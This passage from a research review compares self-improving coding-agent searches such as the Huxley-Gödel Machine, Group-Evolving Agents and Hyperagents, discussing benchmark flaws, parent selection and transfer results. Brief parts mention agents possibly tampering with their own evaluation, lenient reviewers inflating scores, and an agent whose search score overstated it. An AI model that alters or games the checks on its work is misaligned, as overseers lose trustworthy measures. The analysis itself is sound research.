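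Differences in cost make the SWE-bench comparison harder to interpret. The full system cost more than twice as much as either baseline with a known cost. This is probably partly because it succeeded more, producing more working agents to test and better agents that tended to cost more to run. Even so, someone with the same $22,000 could have run either baseline twice and kept the better result. Zhang and colleagues argue that a more expensive method that keeps improving is preferable to one that stagnates. The fixed designer's early plateau supports this argument, but a comparison at equal spending would have tested it directly.

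The best agent also costs more to run than the first one. It makes three attempts at each task and tests every patch, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from extra computation, as with the winning agent in Meta Agent Search. Zhang and colleagues did not test the first agent with three attempts and a way to choose between them. They note that some expensive agents in the archive did worse than cheaper ones, so spending more was not enough by itself.

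### Problems with SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). By then, the best score had reached 80.9 percent. OpenAI had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model could not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. Many of the tests rejected correct solutions, for example by requiring a function name that the task description never mentioned.

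OpenAI also found that all three recent models it examined could recall details of some tasks or their official solutions, which means the models had seen them in training. The four tasks OpenAI uses as examples are all among the 200 that Zhang and colleagues used. The audited models are newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the audit doesn't show that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had seen the same material.

Recall cannot easily explain the rise from 20.0 to 50.0 percent, because the first agent and the best agent used the same model, but it makes 50.0 percent a less reliable measure of the agent's performance on new software problems. Flawed tests could also have misled the search. When a test rejects a correct patch, o1 receives the log of a supposed failure and proposes a fix for a weakness that the agent may not have.

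OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the benchmark's successor, but OpenAI's later *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. Neither audit covered Polyglot.

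## Choosing which archived agent to build on: the Huxley-Gödel Machine and later designs

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours parents with high scores. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue that high-scoring parents often do not produce the best descendants. Their system, first released in October 2025, therefore chooses each parent by how well its descendants have done so far.

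### How well scores predict descendants

*From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026) describes a search for better ways to train language models by reinforcement learning. The search kept three parents in each round. In 11 of 21 rounds, the highest-scoring parent did not produce the best eventual descendant. In 26 of 50 pairs of parents from the same round, the lower-scoring parent produced the better descendant, so choosing the higher-scoring parent did no better than chance. This is a hard test for the scores, though, because the search had already filtered the candidates.

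In that search, some parents may also have had more descendants than others, and so more chances to produce a good one. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) avoids this problem by modifying every parent three times. In each of the four groups of four parents, the parent with the highest test score did not have the largest average improvement. However, a weak parent has more room to improve, so a large improvement does not always mean a good child.

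### Clade metaproductivity

In biology, a clade is an ancestor together with all its descendants. Wang and colleagues define the clade metaproductivity (CMP) of an agent a as

CMP(T, a) = E[max U(a′)], with the maximum over all a′ in C(T_B, a).

Here T is the current archive, T_B is the archive when the budget runs out, and C(T_B, a) is the clade of a in that final archive. U(a′) is the share of tasks that agent a′ can solve. CMP is therefore the expected quality of the best agent in a's branch at the end of the search.

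Wang and colleagues prove that exact knowledge of CMP would be enough to implement Schmidhuber's Gödel Machine in a simplified setting. In this setting, only the final agent matters, tests are repeatable, proofs cost nothing and every modification uses one unit of the budget. The theorem does not cover the real system, which has to estimate CMP from test results:

estimated CMP(a) = tests passed in a's clade / tests attempted in a's clade.

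The estimate is an average, although the definition uses a maximum. If all agents have taken the same number of tests, a parent whose two children score 70 and 10 percent gets the same estimate as an equally good parent whose children both score 40. Wang and colleagues reduce this problem by testing stronger agents more often, which gives them more weight in the average. *Beyond the Node* (2026) criticizes the estimate for counting distant descendants as much as children, even though distant descendants may have little in common with the ancestor. It gives them less weight instead.

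### An example with two parents

Suppose that two agents and their children have each attempted 60 tasks.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Own result | 30 (50%) | 24 (40%) |
| First child | 15 (25%) | 28 (47%) |
| Second child | 18 (30%) | 29 (48%) |
| Whole clade | 63 of 180 (35%) | 81 of 180 (45%) |

Greedy search would return to A, which still has the highest score. Choosing between A and B, the Darwin Gödel Machine would pick A 65 percent of the time, since both have two children. But A's children are much worse than A, while B's are better than B. If later edits turn out like the earlier ones, another child of A would solve about 16 tasks and another child of B about 28, so B is the better choice, as the CMP estimate indicates.

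B's children are also possible parents. They have no descendants yet, so their estimates depend only on their own results.

### Separating new agents from new tests

The Huxley-Gödel Machine does not always pick the agent with the highest estimate, because an agent with few tests may be better than it looks. Instead it uses Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing between uncertain options. For each agent, it draws a random number from the distribution

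Beta(τ(1 + s), τ(1 + f)),

where s and f are the numbers of passed and failed tests in the agent's clade. The agent with the largest number becomes the parent. The distribution is wide when there are few tests, so a little-tested agent sometimes gets a high number. The factor τ is the total budget divided by the remaining budget. It grows during the search and makes the choice less random. In the example, B would beat A about 97 percent of the time with τ = 1 and over 99 percent with τ = 2.

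The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new agent immediately, whereas the Huxley-Gödel Machine decides at every step whether to create an agent or test an existing one on a single task. After N tests, it creates a new agent if the archive holds no more than N^0.6 agents. This allows about 16 agents after 100 tests and 55 after 800, which averages fewer than 15 tests per agent. It again uses Thompson sampling to choose which agent to test, but with each agent's own results only, so an agent that keeps failing soon stops being tested.

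At the end, the system returns the agent whose score distribution has the highest value at a low percentile, so an agent that passed all three of its tests would rank below one that passed 40 of 60.

Short tests can mislead the search. Wang and colleagues run many tests in parallel, and easy tasks tend to finish first, so early scores can be too high. They saw many agents pass their first ten tasks and then do much worse, although the bias had almost disappeared after 50 tests. Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026) also point out in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* that agents attempt different random tasks, so one can look better than another just because it received easier ones.

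### Results of the Huxley-Gödel Machine

To check their CMP estimate, Wang and colleagues compared each agent's predicted value with the best score among its descendants. They left out the agent's own results and the whole branch containing its best descendant, so each prediction came from the agent's other branches. The table gives the correlations, with and without weighting by the number of tests behind each prediction.

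| Predictor and search | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score, greedy search | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Own score, Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| Clade estimate, Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

The clade estimate did better in every column, but its unweighted lead on SWE-bench is small. Wang and colleagues analysed each search separately, so each row comes from a different archive. The Huxley-Gödel Machine modifies agents with high estimates more often, which gives them more chances to produce a good descendant and could raise the correlation. A fairer test would compare both predictors on the same archive, with equal numbers of children.

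Wang and colleagues then compared the three searches with 800 tests each. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 made the modifications and GPT-5 mini solved the tasks. On Polyglot, a large Qwen3-Coder model made the modifications and a small one solved the tasks. Wang and colleagues report one result for each search on each benchmark.

| Search | SWE-bench score (%) | CPU-hours | Polyglot score (%) | CPU-hours |
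|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 40.0 | – | 20.3 | – |
| Greedy search | 50.0 | did not finish | 25.4 | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3 | 1,231 | 27.1 | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7 | 517 | 30.5 | 347 |

The lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine is two tasks out of 60 on SWE-bench. The Polyglot percentages are consistent with a total of 59 tasks, which would make that lead two tasks as well. With one run each, differences this small could easily be luck.

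The saving in computing time is much larger, at 2.4 times on SWE-bench and 6.9 times on Polyglot. Better parents are unlikely to explain it, since all the searches had the same limit of 800 tests. Wang and colleagues attribute it to running modifications and tests in parallel, so processors don't wait for the slowest test to finish. Because the searches differ in their choice of parents, allocation of tests and scheduling, the comparison can't show how much CMP contributed to the scores.

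A longer search, with 8,000 tests on all of SWE-bench Verified, raised the score with GPT-5 mini from 53.2 to 61.4 percent. On SWE-bench Lite tasks that do not appear in SWE-bench Verified, the resulting agent scored 40.1 percent, compared with 34.8 percent for the first agent. This suggests that about five points of the improvement carry over to new tasks. The human-designed SWE-agent scored 39.6 percent with the same model.

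### Changing other parts of the loop

Four later designs also search over coding agents but change something other than the estimate of a parent's promise. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) lets agents from different branches learn from each other's records. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) bases edits on comparisons between test runs. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) improves a code reviewer together with the coder. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) ranks edits before testing them.

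| Design | Models that solve the tasks | Main coding tests | Searches per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group-Evolving Agents | Claude Haiku 4.5, then Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-bench Verified, Polyglot | One reported |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 60-task subsets of SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot | One reported |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 | DeepSWE, Polyglot | One |
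| Scoring edits in advance | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 HumanEval+ problems, 145 Polyglot exercises | Twelve |

The experiments used models and tasks that differ too much to rank these designs by score. Each result is informative only when compared with the baseline from the same experiment.

### Sharing experience between branches

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a useful tool invented in one branch is not available to the others. Group-Evolving Agents addresses this by selecting two parents at a time and letting both read a shared set of records. Each parent contributes its past code changes and its attempt at one failed task, with the logs and the result. o1 suggests changes for each parent, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, but here it reads the shared records. Each parent then produces its own child.

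The system picks the two agents with the highest value of α√ν, where α is the agent's score and ν is its novelty. It calculates novelty much as novelty search does, by comparing each agent with the four that solved the most similar sets of tasks. An agent four times as novel as another needs only half the score to rank equally, though Weng and colleagues describe novelty as a mild influence.

Group-Evolving Agents outperformed a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that used the same models and produced the same number of agents. It scored 71.0 percent on SWE-bench Verified, against 56.7 for the baseline, and 88.3 percent on Polyglot, against 68.3. A run of either method cost about $13,000 on SWE-bench and $1,500 on Polyglot.

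The SWE-bench scores may come from different sets of tasks, so the 14-point lead may not be a like-for-like comparison. A score of 56.7 percent matches 34 of 60 tasks but no whole number of the full benchmark's 500 tasks, while 71.0 percent matches 355 of 500 but no whole number out of 60.

Sharing seems to make better use of what the archive already contains. Weng and colleagues identified nine important tools that appeared during the searches. The best agent from Group-Evolving Agents had eight of them, and the best baseline agent had five. The other four existed elsewhere in the baseline's archive, but its best agent had no way to learn about them. However, Group-Evolving Agents also changes the rule for selecting parents, and the comparison with the baseline does not separate the effect of that change from the effect of sharing.

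### Better evidence for each edit

The Mendel Gödel Machine keeps the Huxley-Gödel Machine's rule for selecting parents but changes what the agent sees before it edits its code. Earlier systems usually showed the agent the log of one failed task. The Mendel Gödel Machine can also show it how the same agent did on two tasks, or how agents from two branches did on the same task. In the second case, an agent that failed can study the log of one that succeeded and adapt the successful approach to its own code instead of copying the other agent's files.

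If an agent fails a task that requires finding the right file, editing it and running the tests, any of these steps could be at fault. If it also fails a task that requires only editing and reading documentation, and both failures have the same cause, the fault must be in the editing. Liu and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that comparing failures in this way makes a change to the agent more likely to repair a real fault. The proof assumes that the comparisons are reliable. Their simulations likewise take the size of the advantage as an input, and the new system does no better than the old one when they set it to zero.

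In the real experiments, the Huxley-Gödel Machine and the Mendel Gödel Machine each had 200 tests and made 24 edits. On SWE-bench Verified, the initial agent scored 68.3 percent, the Huxley-Gödel Machine 73.3 percent and the Mendel Gödel Machine 78.3 percent. On Polyglot, their scores were 50.8, 77.9 and 93.2 percent, respectively. The Mendel Gödel Machine's advantage over the Huxley-Gödel Machine probably comes from better edits, since both systems selected parents in the same way and made the same number of edits. The Mendel Gödel Machine also tests agents more often on tasks that others have failed, which may account for part of the advantage.

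Removing comparisons between tasks lowered the Polyglot score to 79.7 percent, and removing comparisons between branches lowered it to 74.6 percent. The second score is below the 77.9 percent of the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which uses neither type of comparison. Either comparing tasks without comparing branches is harmful, or differences of a few points are mostly noise. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that costs limited the number of repeat runs.

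The best evidence of general improvement in the Mendel Gödel Machine paper comes from benchmarks other than Polyglot. On a set of tasks from SWE-bench Pro, the agent from its Polyglot search scored 26.7 percent, compared with 16.7 percent for the first agent and 13.3 percent for the agent from the Huxley-Gödel Machine. On SWE-bench tasks in several programming languages, the same three agents scored 55.0, 41.7 and 43.3 percent, respectively.

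This design needs an archive of logs but not necessarily weak agents as parents, because a greedy search could keep the logs of its rejected agents and make the same comparisons.

### Improving the reviewer together with the coder

In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, each archived item contains a coding agent, a code reviewer and a meta agent that can edit both. The reviewer grades the coding agent's patches, which gives the search a second score that takes little compute, in addition to the benchmark's tests.

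Switching to a more lenient reviewer would make every coder look better, so Iacob and colleagues divide the search into periods and keep one reviewer fixed within each. At the end of a period, another reviewer can replace it only by doing better on a fixed set of accepted and rejected code changes. After a replacement, the system deletes all scores that depended on the old reviewer but keeps the agents and their ordinary test results. It grades old agents again only when the search returns to them.

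The Red Queen Gödel Machine was compared with a baseline that combined the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search with Hyperagents, a design that also allows edits to the meta agent. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, both searches used GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting to solve the tasks. The Red Queen Gödel Machine's best coder passed 82.1 percent of the held-out tasks, against 75.0 percent for the baseline and 68.8 percent for the model in a standard scaffold. The two searches had looked about equally good at the same cost until the baseline stopped improving. On Polyglot, with GPT-5.5, the Red Queen Gödel Machine's lead was smaller, at 71.7 to 69.9 percent, but it used fewer tokens to find its best agent.

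Both searches choose parents in the same way, so parent selection does not explain these gains. One plausible source is the reviewer's grades. Another is that improving the reviewer also improved the coder, since 83 percent of the accepted edits on DeepSWE and 90 percent on Polyglot changed code that the reviewer and coder share.

Iacob and colleagues also applied the method to writing scientific papers, where no automatic test exists. In the baseline search, the AI reviewer accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones. They corrected this by rewarding new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted AI-written and human-written papers at similar rates. At about the same search cost, a panel of four AI reviewers accepted 38.8 percent of the new writer's papers, compared with 21.8 percent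 of the baseline writer's. No humans reviewed the papers, so these figures may partly reflect preferences the AI reviewers share.

A related experiment changed the tasks during the search instead of changing the reviewer. Agents designed rewards for training a simulated four-legged robot, which at first only had to walk and later faced larger and larger obstacles. All five searches with changing tasks produced rewards that could also teach the robot to jump, compared with three of five when the task stayed the same.

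### Scoring edits before running them

Before a new agent has taken any tests, the formula for Thompson sampling gives it an average draw of 0.5, whatever its edit changed. Darzi and colleagues instead predict the value of an edit from its text. They convert the edit into an embedding of 1,536 numbers and reduce it to eight numbers with a random projection. A linear formula combines these with the parent's score:

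predicted score = w · (parent's score, e₁, …, e₈) + b.

Each search first creates and tests 96 edits to find the weights w and the constant b. It then runs for 24 rounds. In each round, it generates eight edits, tests only the one with the highest predicted score, and keeps the four best agents as possible parents.

All methods had the same total number of tests. The table shows the average percentage of held-out problems solved by the final agents from twelve searches. The method in the second row uses the same procedure but ignores the text of the edits.

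| Method | HumanEval+, GPT-4o | HumanEval+, Claude | Polyglot, GPT-4o | Polyglot, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 81.2 | 82.3 | 22.0 | 57.4 |
| Parent's score only | 84.2 | 85.3 | 23.0 | 60.4 |
| Huxley-Gödel selection | 85.1 | 86.5 | 25.7 | 64.0 |
| Parent's score and edit | 87.0 | 86.6 | 28.4 | 65.2 |

Including the edit improved the average in all four columns. The advantage over Huxley-Gödel selection is less certain. On HumanEval+ with GPT-4o it was 1.9 points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.9 to 4.7, and with Claude there was almost no difference. The predictions correlated only weakly with the measured scores of the 96 edits (rank correlations of 0.18 to 0.34). Preparing the formula also used about two thirds of the tests or more, so this method tested only 24 new agents afterward, while Huxley-Gödel selection tested 144 or 176.

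The experiment is also the best-replicated evidence for Huxley-Gödel selection, although it uses a simplified version that gives every agent the same tests. The final agents scored 3.7 to 6.6 points higher than the first agent on problems the search had not used. The experiment does not show that the clade estimate is better than an agent's own score, because the method that used only the parent's score tested far fewer agents.

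*Predict Before You Modify* (2026) reports a larger effect from predicting what an edit will do. With Hyperagents, the typical search produced agents that solved an average of 17.0 percent of ten preliminary tasks. Adding predictions raised this to 29.5 percent, but revising every draft once without predictions raised it almost as much, to 29.25 percent. Doing both raised it to 36.5 percent, so predictions do seem to add something beyond a second attempt.

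SIFT, a system by Fu and colleagues, uses a language model as a judge instead of a formula. The model reads the full code of a new agent and an existing one and picks the better agent, without seeing any test results. The search can therefore start building on a promising agent before its tests have finished. SIFT combines the judgements into a ranking and chooses parents using both the ranking and test scores. Each time an agent has been a parent, it becomes less likely to be chosen again. Ten comparisons cost about $0.44, while running an agent on 50 Polyglot tasks costs about $6.

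SIFT reached 35.1 percent on the full Polyglot benchmark with o3-mini solving the tasks, and three repeat runs scored between 32.0 and 35.6 percent. A run without the judge reached 29.8 percent, which suggests that the judge helped, though the strongest results used GPT-5.4 as the judge, a much newer model than o3-mini. Fu and colleagues also report a narrow lead over the Huxley-Gödel Machine, 31.1 to 30.5 percent, with the same Qwen model. These two scores are probably not comparable, because the 30.5 percent comes from Wang and colleagues and matches 18 of 59 tasks, but no whole number of the 225 tasks in the full benchmark.

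Fu and colleagues tested how well search scores identify the best agent on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of long command-line tasks. They ran the selected agents three times on all 89 tasks. The agent with the highest search score, 19 out of 50, averaged 28.1 percent, slightly below the first agent's 29.2 percent. The agent that the judge ranked highest had a search score of 18 but averaged 36.7 percent. The judge had detected that the main new feature of the agent that scored 19, a step for checking its own work, was switched off by default.

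## Hyperagents: making the method of improvement editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine can become better at improving itself because its tasks and its self-modifications both involve coding. In *Hyperagents* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues point out that this does not hold for other kinds of task, giving the example of an agent that gets better at writing poetry but not at editing its code. The group, from Meta and several universities, posted the paper in March 2026 and revised it in November. The paper's lead author also led the work on the Darwin Gödel Machine.

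Agents in the original system also cannot change the diagnosis prompt, which people wrote for software tasks. Another agent could be added to improve the diagnosis, but nothing would improve that agent. Zhang and colleagues instead put the agent that makes modifications inside the program it modifies.

### One program with two jobs

A hyperagent is a single editable program that contains both a task agent and a meta agent. The meta agent can change how the program solves tasks, and it can also rewrite its own code, which changes how later modifications are made. Zhang and colleagues built a system on this idea called DGM-Hyperagents, which keeps the archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine.

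The first hyperagent is minimal. Its task agent passes the task to the foundation model in one call and returns the answer. Its meta agent has a shell tool and an editing tool. It receives the location of earlier evaluation results, the number of rounds left and a one-line instruction to modify any part of the code.

Each round starts with parent selection, which uses nearly the same formula as the Darwin Gödel Machine. The formula now compares each agent's score with the average score of the three best agents so far, instead of a fixed 0.5, which keeps selection from weakening as scores rise. If the top three average 0.80, an agent at 0.80 is 1.9 times as likely to become a parent as one at 0.70 with the same number of children. Under the old rule, the ratio would be 1.08.

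The parent's meta agent then edits a copy of the whole program. The system tests this child on a few tasks and, if it does well enough, on the rest. Every child that still runs joins the archive, whatever its score. If the search later picks a child as a parent, its own version of the meta agent makes the next change.

In the main experiments, the agents cannot change the foundation model, the tasks, the evaluator, the number of rounds or the rule for selecting parents. Zhang and colleagues fixed these parts to keep the runs comparable and, as a safety measure, to prevent agents from tampering with their own evaluation. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a roadmap for research on recursive self-improvement, notes that a system can have an editable meta agent without having editable rules for evaluating or accepting agents.

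### Reviewing papers and training robots

The main experiments used two tasks outside ordinary software work. In paper review, the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a leading conference accepted it. In robot reward design, the agent writes a reward function, the code that scores a simulated robot's behaviour while the robot learns. During the search, the agent wrote rewards for training a four-legged robot to walk forward, and in the held-out test it wrote rewards for training the robot to raise its torso as high as possible. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the modifications and wrote the reward functions, and GPT-4o reviewed the papers.

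Zhang and colleagues ran each method five times for 100 rounds, with both tasks in the same run. They then chose the best agent from each run without looking at the test tasks. The table gives median test scores with 95 percent bootstrap intervals. With five runs, such an interval is the range from the lowest run to the highest.

| Method | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
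| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Fixed meta agent | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Customised Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

On both tasks, the worst run of the full system beat the best run without an archive and the best run with a fixed meta agent. If two methods were equally good, all five runs of one would beat all five runs of the other less than 1 percent of the time. This is much stronger evidence than the single SWE-bench runs behind the Darwin Gödel Machine's comparisons.

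The gap on paper review is misleading, though. The first agent scored 0.0 because it did not return its answers in the required format, so the evaluator counted them all as wrong. Guessing would have scored about 0.5, since one agent that accepted 99 percent of the papers was right 49 percent of the time. The reduced versions' median of 0.0 means that at least three of their five runs never produced a reviewer whose answers counted, so it does not measure how well those agents could judge a paper. For the full system, the improvement in judgement is closer to the rise from 0.5 to 0.71.

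The staged tests made this hurdle harder to clear. Each new agent first reviewed ten papers and wrote three reward functions. If all its reviews were wrong or none of its reward functions worked, testing stopped on both tasks and the agent scored zero on everything it had not attempted. An agent that had fixed its review format could therefore still fail if none of its reward functions worked.

A simple reward for torso height, which teaches the robot to stand as tall as it can, scores 0.348. The best runs of both reduced versions also scored exactly 0.348. Hyperagents almost always wrote rewards that made the robot jump, which raises the torso further but requires the robot to crouch first. The small difference in score comes from jumping instead of standing.

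### What the two reduced versions test

Without an archive, each new agent replaces its predecessor whatever its score, so this version is a linear search. A bad edit to the meta agent can do lasting damage, because the damaged meta agent then has to make the repair. The experiment shows that the system benefits from being able to return to earlier agents. It can't show how much of that benefit comes from keeping weak agents, because it didn't include a greedy version that keeps only the best one. Zhang and colleagues do report that many lineages of the best agents passed through lower-scoring ancestors.

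In the other reduced version, the initial meta agent made every modification. It was a weak designer with a one-line instruction. The similar test of the Darwin Gödel Machine also used a weak, fixed designer.

The customised Darwin Gödel Machine is closer to a competent fixed procedure. Zhang and colleagues rewrote its diagnosis prompt by hand, replacing the software issue and hidden tests with a description of the task and a report on the agent's results. The agents could still rewrite their own code but not this prompt. The change raised the median on paper review from 0.0 to 0.590, and on robot reward design from 0.0 to 0.348. Hyperagents had higher medians on both tasks, but neither difference was statistically significant. In these experiments, the clearest benefit of an editable meta agent is that nobody has to write a new prompt for each kind of task.

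Hyperagents offered no advantage on coding, where the original prompt fits the task. Their median score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4 to 26.7 percent, and the best of the five runs reached 28.0 percent. With the same models and number of rounds, the Darwin Gödel Machine had risen from 14.2 to 30.7 percent, a slightly smaller gain but a higher final score.

The changes to the task agents were mostly practical. In one run, the meta agent first told the paper reviewer to be "rigorous and critical". This proved unreliable, so it later substituted a procedure that lists a paper's weaknesses and then applies explicit acceptance rules. For the robot, it added a list of the variables the simulator provides, which stopped the model from writing rewards that used nonexistent variables. The best reviewers beat the one built into The AI Scientist-v2, which scored 0.630 on the same test.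 Their median lead was eight of the 100 test papers. The score measures agreement with past decisions, not the quality of a review, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have memorised some public outcomes.

### Measuring the ability to improve

A higher task score does not show that the meta agent has become better at its own job. To measure that separately, Zhang and colleagues define improvement@k, or imp@k. A meta agent M starts from a task agent A and may produce up to k new task agents. Then

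imp@k(M, A) = S(A*) − S(A),

where S is the test score and A* is the new agent with the best validation score. M stays the same throughout and makes every change, so the measure reflects its present skill, not the skill it might give itself. The measure treats all gains alike, although going from 0.7 to 0.8 may be much harder than going from 0.0 to 0.1.

For the test, they needed a task that the search had never used. They chose grading solutions to problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, where the agent has to match the grade given by a human expert. From each of the five runs on papers and robots, they took one hyperagent whose descendants had improved on it. For agent i, with score α_i and descendants D(i), the selection score was

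G(i) = (1/|D(i)|) Σ (α_j − α_i) × 0.6^d(i,j), summed over all j in D(i),

where d(i,j) is the number of modifications between i and its descendant j. A child's improvement counts at 60 percent and a grandchild's at 36 percent. Only agents with at least three descendants were eligible. Like the clade estimate in the Huxley-Gödel Machine, this judges an agent by its descendants. But it rewards improvement over the ancestor, so a strong agent with equally strong descendants scores zero.

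Zhang and colleagues then transferred either the whole hyperagent, only its task agent, or only its meta agent. When they transferred only one agent, they took the other from the first hyperagent. The table shows imp@50 on mathematics grading.

| Transferred part | Five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.000 |
| Task agent | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.100 |
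| Meta agent | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.630 |

The benefit appeared in every run, and nearly all of it came from the meta agent. This is the paper's best evidence that the search improved the method of improvement, because the transferred meta agents had never worked on mathematics. In the corresponding test, agents from the customised Darwin Gödel Machine had a median gain of 0.0 and a best gain of 0.010.

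The transfer result also helps address a doubt about experiments that hold the designer fixed: an old editor may work poorly on code that has changed a great deal since its own version. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) reanalyses runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine and finds no sign that better agents make better edits. Self-editing mainly kept more of the children working. On SWE-bench, the share of attempts that produced a working agent rose from 43 percent in the first half of the run to 55 percent in the second, but fell from 42 to 23 percent when the initial agent was kept as the editor. Outdated editors can't explain the transfer result, because both the initial and the transferred meta agents started from the same simple task agent and stayed fixed for 50 rounds.

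Formatting still makes this result hard to interpret. The first task agent scored 0.0 on mathematics grading because of formatting, the same reason as on paper review, and four of the five runs with the initial meta agent ended at 0.01 or below. A meta agent that reliably reads the evaluation results and detects that every answer has failed would have a large advantage, even if it had learned little else. Starting from a task agent that already returned valid grades would show how much of the 0.620 remains without that advantage.

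### A performance tracker and a memory

Zhang and colleagues attribute the transfer to general tools that the meta agents had added to their own code without being asked. One, a performance tracker, records each generation's score and task with the time, and calculates a trend as the average of the latest five scores minus the average of the five before them. Others summarise recent evaluation results in the meta agent's prompt, or change its instructions according to the number of rounds left, from ambitious redesigns early to cautious repairs near the end.

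The second main tool is a memory file that later generations can read. In one run, it held notes on several paper reviewers. The reviewer from generation 55 was right 63 percent of the time but accepted too few papers. Generation 64's was more balanced and was right 61 percent of the time. Generation 66's accepted 94 percent of the papers, and its accuracy fell to 52 percent. According to a note, a change in generation 65 had overcorrected. The next entry was a plan for stricter rejection criteria, with a target of 62 to 64 percent.

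These notes give a later meta agent information that an archive of code and scores does not contain. They resemble the list of failures and attempted fixes in ADIAS, but people designed that list, while the hyperagent wrote these notes itself. Some of the lessons may be wrong. For example, scores of 63 and 61 percent on 100 papers differ by only two papers, and a repeat evaluation could reverse their order.

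The evidence that these tools caused the transfer is qualitative. Zhang and colleagues separated the meta agent from the task agent, but did not remeasure imp@50 after removing the tracker or the memory from a transferred meta agent. A plain instruction to read the latest evaluation results before editing might have achieved a similar result.

### Whether the improvements accumulate

If a better meta agent produces still better meta agents, progress should speed up. Zhang and colleagues tested for part of this effect by letting the transferred hyperagents continue to modify themselves on mathematics grading for 200 rounds. They reached a median of 0.640 (range 0.550 to 0.720), which was not significantly different from the 0.610 (range 0.510 to 0.680) reached by searches that started from the minimal first hyperagent. The transferred agents improved faster early on, but the other searches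 had nearly caught up by the end.

The transferred meta agents had reached 0.630 after 50 rounds in the earlier experiment, when they could not change. Another 150 rounds and permission to edit the meta agent added only 0.010 to the median. There may be little room for improvement in mathematics grading above that level, since ProofAutoGrader, a grader designed by experts, scored 0.670 on the same test.

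Hyperagents could still improve on that grader. When the search started with ProofAutoGrader as the task agent and a transferred meta agent, the best result scored 0.700. On the full benchmark, which includes the solutions used in the search, accuracy rose from 56.1 to 60.1 percent. The new grader was better at recognising partly correct solutions, which ProofAutoGrader often marked as completely right or completely wrong. Its instructions also state how common each grade should be, such as about 35 percent for full marks and 6 percent for almost correct. This probably helps on the benchmark but could make the grader less accurate on a different mix of solutions.

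None of these experiments demonstrates self-accelerating improvement. To show it, researchers would have to give successive meta agents from one lineage equal resources and find that each produces a larger improvement than the last. The transfer test compares only the initial meta agent with one later version from each run. Zhang and colleagues describe acceleration as a possibility and report that progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds. They suggest the fixed tasks and evaluation may be the reason.

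The experiments also compare methods by number of rounds, not by computation, and an evolved agent can call the model more times per round. A run of 100 rounds on the paper and robot tasks used about 84 million tokens (the chunks of text that models process), 33 million for self-modification and the rest for testing.

### Letting agents choose the parents

In a smaller trial, Zhang and colleagues also made parent selection editable. The search began by picking parents at random, and from then on the newest agent in the archive supplied the selection rule. They compared this with random selection throughout and with the usual hand-made rule, running each five times. The table shows the average of the two test scores, for papers and robots. The first agent's average was 0.030.

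| Parent selection | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.428 | 0.407–0.432 |
| Editable | 0.491 | 0.387–0.512 |
| Hand-made | 0.532 | 0.384–0.586 |

The editable rule came between the other two, and none of the differences was significant. In every run, the agents soon replaced random selection with a version of the upper confidence bound, a textbook rule that adds a bonus to the score of options the search has rarely tried:

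bonus = c × √(ln(N + 1)/(n + 1)).

Here n is the number of children an agent has, N is the total number of children, and c sets how much the search explores. Later versions added bonuses for diversity and for recent agents. Some increased c by 40 percent whenever the scores in the archive became too similar. Zhang and colleagues think these rules became too complicated and too sensitive to their settings to beat the simpler hand-made rule. The arrangement is also risky because a single agent with a poor selection rule controls the next choice for the whole archive.

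On these tasks, having earlier agents to return to mattered far more than choosing carefully among them. Random selection achieved about 80 percent of the improvement that the hand-made rule did, while the two medians for the version without an archive average only about 0.06.

### Editable meta agents in other experiments

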